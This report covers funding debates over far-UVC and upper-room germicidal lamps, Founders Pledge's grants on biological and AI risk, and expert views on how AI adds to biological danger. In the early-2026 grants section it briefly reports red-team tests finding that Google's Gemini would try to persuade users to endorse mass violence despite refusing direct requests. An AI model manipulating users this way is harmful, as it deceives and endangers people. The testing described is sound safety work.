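In August 2023 Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work against biological catastrophe, listed $3,425,000 of grants relevant to GUV, all of it for far-UVC. Bettle and Ruhl knew of no similar grants for upper-room lamps, although these had been in use for decades. They worried that donors were drawn to an exciting new technology when an older one might be good enough, and they called some funders' decision to go "all in" on far-UVC misguided.

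Bettle and Ruhl think far-UVC is probably more effective than conventional upper-room lamps and has higher potential, but they object to choosing a winner early. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that far-UVC is meaningfully more cost-effective, and a 40 per cent chance that conventional lamps are as good or better. Donors should then look for projects that would still be valuable in the second case.

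Wavelength-agnostic funding supports GUV in general. It includes trials that compare far-UVC with conventional lamps, research on indoor pollution, and advocacy for GUV that does not single out far-UVC. It excludes both private investment in new far-UVC light sources and campaigns that promote far-UVC at the expense of other lamps. The same caution applies to conventional lamps, because if they spread widely first, buildings might be stuck with them even if far-UVC proved better, and an accident with badly installed ones could turn people against both kinds.

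The 60/40 example is less decisive than it looks, because it leaves out how much better far-UVC might be. A 60 per cent chance that far-UVC is many times better in the worst pandemics could justify spending nearly everything on it. The odds justify hedging only if funding far-UVC damages the prospects of conventional lamps. Rushing far-UVC into schools might do that, but paying for a study of its effect on people's eyes would not. Bettle and Ruhl accept this, and say that research to bring one wavelength "up to speed" with the other is compatible with their approach.

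The same 1Day Sooner commenter used this point to defend the funders. The commenter argued that far-UVC needs more research money because people know less about it, and that the research could lead to much wider use of GUV because far-UVC may be easier to install. The market for far-UVC is also too small to pay for proper safety studies, the commenter said, so they might not be done rigorously without philanthropic money. *Exploring Far-UVC* adds that no single regulator oversees the lamps, so a company that paid for expensive clinical research would not get official approval in return. The commenter agreed that donors should be wavelength-agnostic when they pay for installations.

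This is a good reply to the evidence from the grants, because spending only on far-UVC research is not a sign of hype if that is where the unanswered questions are. Open Philanthropy also asked many of the questions that Bettle and Ruhl wanted answered in its *(Request for Information) Evaluation of Germicidal Far-UVC* (2023). It invited evidence on ozone, damage to materials, the number of infections in real settings, and reasons the technology might fail. It was open to other technologies too, but only "with compelling arguments".

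But the reply holds only if conventional lamps need much less research, which looks doubtful after their disappointing trial in Australian care homes. Researchers know how to build and install upper-room lamps, but not how well the lamps work against ordinary respiratory viruses outside a tuberculosis ward. A donor could reasonably have paid to find that out in 2023, and Bettle and Ruhl rightly noticed that nobody seemed to be doing so.

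Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since changed its priorities, and Ruhl later joined its biosecurity team. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in May 2026, places GUV, including far-UVC, outside the team's core priorities and says the team is "much less likely" to fund such work. The team prefers protective equipment, air filters and disinfectant vapours. The document doesn't explain the change, so it is unclear whether the team came to share Bettle and Ruhl's doubts or found other options it liked better.

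Filters have also become a serious rival on price. Kaufman, in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, answers an analysis by Damon Binder that had found filters cheaper than far-UVC. Binder had assumed a $2,500 lamp. Kaufman substituted a $500 one and found that in a room of 30 square metres it cost $53 over five years for each equivalent air change per hour, the same as the cheapest filter. That filter is very noisy at full speed, and running it at half speed doubles the cost. In a room eight times as large, the lamp cost $230 and the half-speed filter $848. (The lamp would cost about $270 if its gradual fading were included, as it was for the small room.)

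Binder accepted the correction about the cheaper lamp. The comparison is still uncertain, because Kaufman relied on a computer model in which the lamp's effect varied about a hundredfold between pathogens. Filters also remove smoke and pollen, which ultraviolet light does not. But the price of far-UVC has fallen enough since 2023 to change which option is cheapest in some rooms. That is a good reason not to commit to one technology early, and it suggests that donors should stay open to filters as well as to different wavelengths of ultraviolet light.

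### Five years or twenty-five

Bettle and Ruhl would accept a slower rollout to keep the public's trust. People have heard for decades that ultraviolet light causes cancer, and nearly everyone the two interviewed raised public reaction as a problem. They cite a second-hand account of a health system in North Africa that installed conventional ultraviolet lamps and switched them all off after one person was accidentally exposed.

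Surveys from late 2022 were more encouraging. Few Americans had heard of GUV, but most responded favourably when they read about it, and mentioning "UV" made no significant difference. Respondents slightly preferred far-UVC to upper-room lamps, but Bettle and Ruhl give this preference little weight because the survey described far-UVC as having "little to no effects" on skin or eyes.

They argue that waiting costs less than it seems to, because catastrophic pandemics are rare and most of the danger lies in the future. They start with forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from its users. These gave a 38 per cent chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100. If that happened, there was a 14 per cent chance that a natural pandemic would be the cause and a 28 per cent chance that biotechnology would be. The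 chance of a biological catastrophe is then

0.38 × (0.14 + 0.28) = 0.16

or about 16 per cent. Bettle and Ruhl say this assumes that the two causes are independent, but adding them actually requires that they exclude each other, so that no catastrophe counts twice. If they were independent, the answer would be 0.38 × (1 − 0.86 × 0.72), or about 14.5 per cent.

The mistake is small and does not affect the argument, which depends more on when the danger comes than on how large it is. Bettle and Ruhl expect the danger to grow as biotechnology becomes cheaper and more powerful, and two experts they interviewed agreed. They conclude that the difference between deploying GUV in 5 years and in 25 is smaller than it may seem.

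They illustrate this with a hypothetical graph but no figures. A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows how likely a backlash would have to be for waiting to make sense. Suppose a fast rollout is complete after 5 years, but with probability b it provokes a backlash that ends the use of GUV for good. A slow rollout takes 25 years and provokes no backlash. Once in place, GUV gives full protection for the rest of the 77 years to 2100. If F is the share of the total risk that comes after year 5, and S the share that comes after year 25, the fast rollout prevents (1 − b) × F on average and the slow one prevents S. Waiting is better when

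b > 1 − S / F

With constant risk, F is 72/77 and S is 52/77, so b must be more than 1 − 52/72, or about 28 per cent. The table also gives results for a yearly risk that rises steadily from zero or falls steadily to zero.

| Yearly risk to 2100 | Share of risk between years 5 and 25 | Backlash probability above which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|
| Rising from zero | 10% | 10% |
| Constant | 26% | 28% |
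| Falling to zero | 42% | 48% |

The closest Bettle and Ruhl come to estimating b is the 15 per cent chance they gave of a health problem halting full-room far-UVC. This isn't quite the same as b, because conventional lamps might stay in use despite such a problem and waiting might not prevent it. But if b were 15 per cent, waiting twenty years would be worthwhile with rising risk and a mistake with constant risk, so their conclusion depends heavily on the risk growing over time.

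The calculation also favours the slow rollout by assuming that it carries no risk of backlash. If the slow rollout had a 10 per cent chance of backlash, the threshold with constant risk would rise from 28 to 35 per cent. Bettle and Ruhl acknowledge that people might be unusually willing to accept the lamps soon after COVID, which would make delay riskier. The 1Day Sooner commenter liked the argument for later deployment but pointed out that people can learn some of what they need to know about GUV only by installing it.

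Everyday illness is also a reason not to wait. Colds, flu and tuberculosis already harm people without any advance in biotechnology, so the constant-risk threshold is a better guide for a donor who cares mainly about people alive now. The report is meant for both this donor and one who cares only about future catastrophes, but the first should be less patient.

Bettle and Ruhl say the danger could come sooner if AI advances quickly and helps people engineer pathogens before governments have rules to prevent it. If rules introduced later worked, the risk would be highest early on and then fall, as in the last row of the table. A twenty-year wait would then make sense only if a fast rollout had about an even chance of provoking a permanent backlash. If the risk rose early and stayed high, the threshold would be closer to the 28 per cent for constant risk. In 2026 Coefficient Giving said it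 wanted to "spend more and spend faster", partly because AI could make biological weapons easier to develop.

A shorter delay is much easier to justify. Finishing the rollout in 8 years instead of 5 would be worthwhile if it avoided a chance of backlash of about 4 per cent, assuming constant risk, or 8 per cent, assuming falling risk. Even if AI makes the danger arrive sooner, pausing for a few years to complete a large trial could be worthwhile.

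## What Founders Pledge funds against AI and biological catastrophe

Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund aims to reduce the chance and harm of worldwide disasters, including pandemics, war and dangerous AI. Anyone can donate to it. Ruhl launched it in October 2022 and managed it at first. In *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (christian.r, 2022), he said it would focus especially on relations between great powers.

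Ruhl joined Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team in June 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Christian Ruhl*, though Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* describes him as co-lead of the Fund for 2025 and part of 2026. Founders Pledge then hired Libbie Prescott, a molecular biologist and former US diplomat, to lead its work on catastrophic risks (*Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott*). Sammy Martin, who had worked on forecasting AI catastrophes, also joined in 2025 and is now the team's senior researcher.

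It is unclear who runs the Fund now. Founders Pledge's staff profile *Libbie Prescott* still listed her as overseeing it in November 2026. But Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* names Matt Lerner, the head of research, as program lead and does not list Prescott. Lerner is probably in charge, since staff profiles easily go out of date, as Bettle's did. Founders Pledge does not name Bettle in its accounts of the Fund's team or grants.

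### The worst pandemics

Ruhl set out Founders Pledge's biological strategy in its 2023 guide, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*. He argues that efforts to prevent the worst pandemics get little money relative to the harm those pandemics cause. Most outbreaks are small, but a few do more harm than many of the others combined. If nine outbreaks each killed 100,000 people and a tenth killed 50 million, the tenth would account for 98 per cent of the deaths. Ruhl estimates that less than 2 per cent of government spending on health security is relevant to preventing catastrophic events.

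That estimate depends on what counts as relevant, since ordinary disease surveillance might also catch a catastrophic pandemic early. The argument also holds only if the worst pandemics are not too rare. A pandemic that would kill a thousand times as many people as another, but is ten thousand times less likely, does less harm on average. History gives some idea of the odds for natural diseases, but much less for the engineered pathogens that Ruhl thinks donors should often prioritise.

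The guide turns this argument into a set of impact multipliers. Ruhl prefers defences that work against any pathogen, including one that could cause human extinction, and he generally puts prevention ahead of response. He also favours advocacy, and projects whose everyday benefits will win broad political support. He advises donors to avoid work that could help an attacker, including publishing dangerous information. GUV does well on most of these criteria, and Ruhl lists it as a promising option alongside protective equipment, early warning systems and safeguards against the misuse of AI.

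When Founders Pledge released the guide, it recommended two organisations in *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks*. One was SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds on the work of the biologist Kevin Esvelt. It tries to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities to people who might misuse them, detect new pathogens early, and defend people against those that get through. Its projects include the Nucleic Acid Observatory, an early warning system, and research on GUV.

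Founders Pledge's *SecureBio* recommended unrestricted funding for the organisation, partly to expand its team working on the misuse of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It also said that SecureBio satisfied every impact multiplier in Ruhl's guide. This is weaker support than it sounds, because Ruhl drew on Esvelt's writing in the guide, so an organisation built on Esvelt's ideas was likely to score well.

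The other recommendation was the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories buy custom DNA for legitimate research, but somebody could also use it to make a dangerous pathogen. Screening means checking the customer and the requested sequence. In 2023 no country required screening by law, and many companies, but not all, did it voluntarily.

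Founders Pledge's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science* gives two main reasons for the choice. NTI, a security nonprofit that Founders Pledge already recommended for its biological work, had set up IBBIS, and IBBIS's leader, Piers Millett, had worked for the body that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. There is now some evidence of progress. In Manifund's *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU*, a technical lead at IBBIS reports that companies in the United States, the European Union and China have adopted its screening tool. The technical lead was seeking funding at the time, but adoption is fairly easy to check.

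The Fund has since made grants to SecureBio, as Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* confirms, and to Blueprint Biosecurity, which produced the 2025 report on far-UVC. One of the Blueprint grants listed in Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* supported a workshop on protective equipment rather than work on far-UVC. Giving What We Can, which promotes effective giving, used to recommend the Fund. It stopped because it limited its list to the choices of evaluators it had looked into, not because it had judged the Fund's grants.

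In 2025 the Fund gave about $1.68 million to ten projects. None was for GUV, and none was for biology alone. The largest grant, $400,000, went to research on how to end a nuclear war after it has started. Three others dealt partly with the overlap between AI and biology:

- $250,000 to the Center for a New American Security, for talks on AI among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan
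- $200,000 to INHR, for unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts
- $150,000 to the Institute for Progress, to improve the US government's technical decisions about AI and biosecurity

These choices fit the Fund's original interest in great powers better than they fit Ruhl's list of biological defences. One reason may be that much larger donors already pay for those defences. Coefficient Giving (2026) said it was allocating around $1 billion that year to AI safety and catastrophic biological risk, whereas the Fund had granted less than $3.6 million in total by the end of 2025. Founders Pledge now says it works with Coefficient Giving to fill gaps in biosecurity and bring in new donors, so that the field depends less on any one funder.

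### Four areas of work on AI

Tom Barnes, a Founders Pledge researcher who spent part of 2024 on secondment to the UK government, wrote the charity's guide to AI, *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024). He expected very capable general AI within a couple of decades and possibly within a few years. He thought companies were racing to build it without enough caution, and that governments were too poorly equipped and too open to the companies' influence to stop them.

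Barnes recommended four areas for donors, and Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* names an organisation for each.

| Area | Recommended organisation | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Advises the UK government on extreme risks |
| Government capacity | Institute for Law and AI | Researches legal questions about AI |
| Coordination between major players | Effective Institutions Project | Tries to influence companies, governments and donors |
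| Technical safety | FAR.AI | Researches how to make AI systems safe |

Resilience here means preparing in case prevention fails, for example by making contingency plans and building reliable ways to shut down AI systems. This resembles Ruhl's approach to pandemics, although Ruhl had written that donors understood biological risk much better than risk from advanced AI.

The announcement does not explain each choice, but Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* makes a fuller case for one of them. The project connects AI companies with safety researchers, commissions research on how institutions such as the US National Security Council could prepare, and advises donors. Founders Pledge believed that no other organisation was trying to bring large mainstream donors into the field and get its separate camps talking. A small grant could therefore have a large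 effect, though it would be very hard to measure, and the case rests on that leverage rather than on trials, as it does in Bettle's work on modern slavery.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Founders Pledge posted a version of the guide, disputed several steps in its argument. Barnes had compared AI companies to factories that pollute a river, because the risks they take could harm other people. The reader replied that an AI catastrophe would kill the developers too, so they already have a reason to be careful. The reader thought the main problem was that nobody can predict what widespread AI will do, and that this called for research more than taxes or similar regulation.

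The reply does not quite work, because developers who expect to share in a disaster will take their own deaths into account but not necessarily everyone else's, and they keep much of the profit if things go well. But the reader was right that ignorance is a separate problem from bad incentives and needs a different solution. The reader also argued that an AI system with goals unlike ours might pursue them through trade and the law, as most people do, instead of by seizing power. If so, strong legal institutions would be a form of protection, and Barnes's emphasis on government capacity would still make sense.

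### The grants of early 2026

Founders Pledge has recently spent more on reducing ignorance than on changing incentives. Martin describes five Founders Pledge grants in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), and about two-thirds of the money was for testing AI models.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether models manipulate people |
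| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | Further tests of manipulation |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and communications in the UK |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard of test results |

The total is $1,164,600. Individual donors in the Founders Pledge community gave $200,000 of it, so the Fund contributed slightly less than $1 million. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists the Future Matters grant at a slightly lower $295,960 and dates it to July.

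The two largest testing grants support the EU AI Office, which was due to gain powers on 2 August 2026 to enforce the EU's rules on advanced AI. Martin argues that the office had the authority to act on manipulation but lacked the tests it needed, and that Google was the only major developer tracking the danger in its published safety framework. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests to do so. After FAR.AI reported this, Google built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

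That is an unusually clear example of a test changing a product. It is less clear how much manipulation adds to the risk of a worldwide catastrophe. Martin argues that this added risk could become serious once people rely on far more capable systems to make decisions, especially if those systems can also help cause mass harm. The timing was also tight, since the Fund dates both grants to June, about two months before the deadline, and the work at Apart was part of a six-month project.

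The EvalEval grant addresses a simpler problem, which is that two laboratories can run the same test on the same model with different, unrecorded settings and get different scores. The coalition has written a common format for results, which the US government's AI testing centre has adopted, and the grant pays for a public website where people can compare results.

The other two grants aim to protect and coordinate existing institutions. Martin thinks that political support for the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, has weakened, and that defending the institute now would be cheaper than rebuilding it later. Future Matters helps organisations share information and agree on how to respond to new developments. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can break into computer networks on its own, dozens of groups worked out their responses separately and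 sometimes contradicted one another in public. Coordination should save effort, though it could also lead 130 organisations to make the same mistake.

### How much AI adds to biological risk

In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, brought together more than 50 experts on AI and biology. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes two ways the participants thought AI could increase biological risks. General chatbots could give more people access to knowledge that used to require training, and specialised design tools could let experts attempt things they couldn't do before.

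The experts disagreed about how much difference this makes in practice. Some thought AI could reduce the time and expertise that dangerous work requires. Others pointed out that biology still depends on practical skills that are hard to learn from text, and that experiments often fail for unclear reasons. Someone who gets a good answer from a chatbot may therefore be unable to act on it.

A made-up example shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose an attack requires both a sound plan and successful practical work, and AI makes a sound plan ten times as likely without making the practical work any easier. An attempt is then ten times as likely to succeed, which is alarming. But if the practical work fails 999 times in 1,000, each attempt still has at most a one in 1,000 chance of success. The overall danger also depends on how many people try, and that number could grow as AI spreads.

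Better measurements would narrow the disagreement, but they take time. One participant noted that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. The meeting's conclusions now have the same problem, since they are about eighteen months old. The participants warned against assuming that impressive answers amount to real capability or that today's obstacles will last.

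They agreed more about what to do. They wanted several layers of defence: safeguards on AI models, screening of DNA orders, monitoring for outbreaks, and preparation for an attack that gets through. In the example above, screening that stopped nine attempts in ten would cancel out the tenfold increase. But NTI warns that AI might also help attackers get past screening and disease surveillance, or make medical treatments less effective. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* recommends using AI to strengthen those defences.

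Founders Pledge's proposals largely follow this layered approach. Ruhl's guide recommends DNA screening, defences that work against any pathogen, and safeguards against AI misuse. The 2025 grants added funding for international talks and technical advice for the US government. Screening and general defences are useful even if AI adds little to the risk, so donors can fund them without first settling that disagreement.

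The 2026 testing grants match the experts' concerns less closely. The experts saw slow testing as a central obstacle to managing biological risk from AI, but the tests Founders Pledge paid for were about manipulation. This may be sensible if other funders already cover biology and few cover manipulation. EvalEval's common format could also make biological tests easier to compare, and some of Future Matters' networks deal with biosecurity.

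### What Bettle has said about AI

In the GUV report, Bettle and Ruhl mention that AI could make biological dangers arrive sooner. Bettle does not appear to have commented publicly on AI risk since.

Bettle's forum comments on AI are about other subjects. In the one on consciousness, she accepts that it might be limited to living things, which would justify treating animals and machines differently, but doubts that the answer is so simple. She also welcomes an experiment in which supporters of two rival theories agreed in advance which results would favour each.

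Bettle also commented on dental care in poorer countries, a subject closer to her usual work. She saw great potential in machine learning for diagnosing disease, but suspected that most people would not yet trust it over a human. For teeth, she thought preventing decay with fluoride was the better investment.
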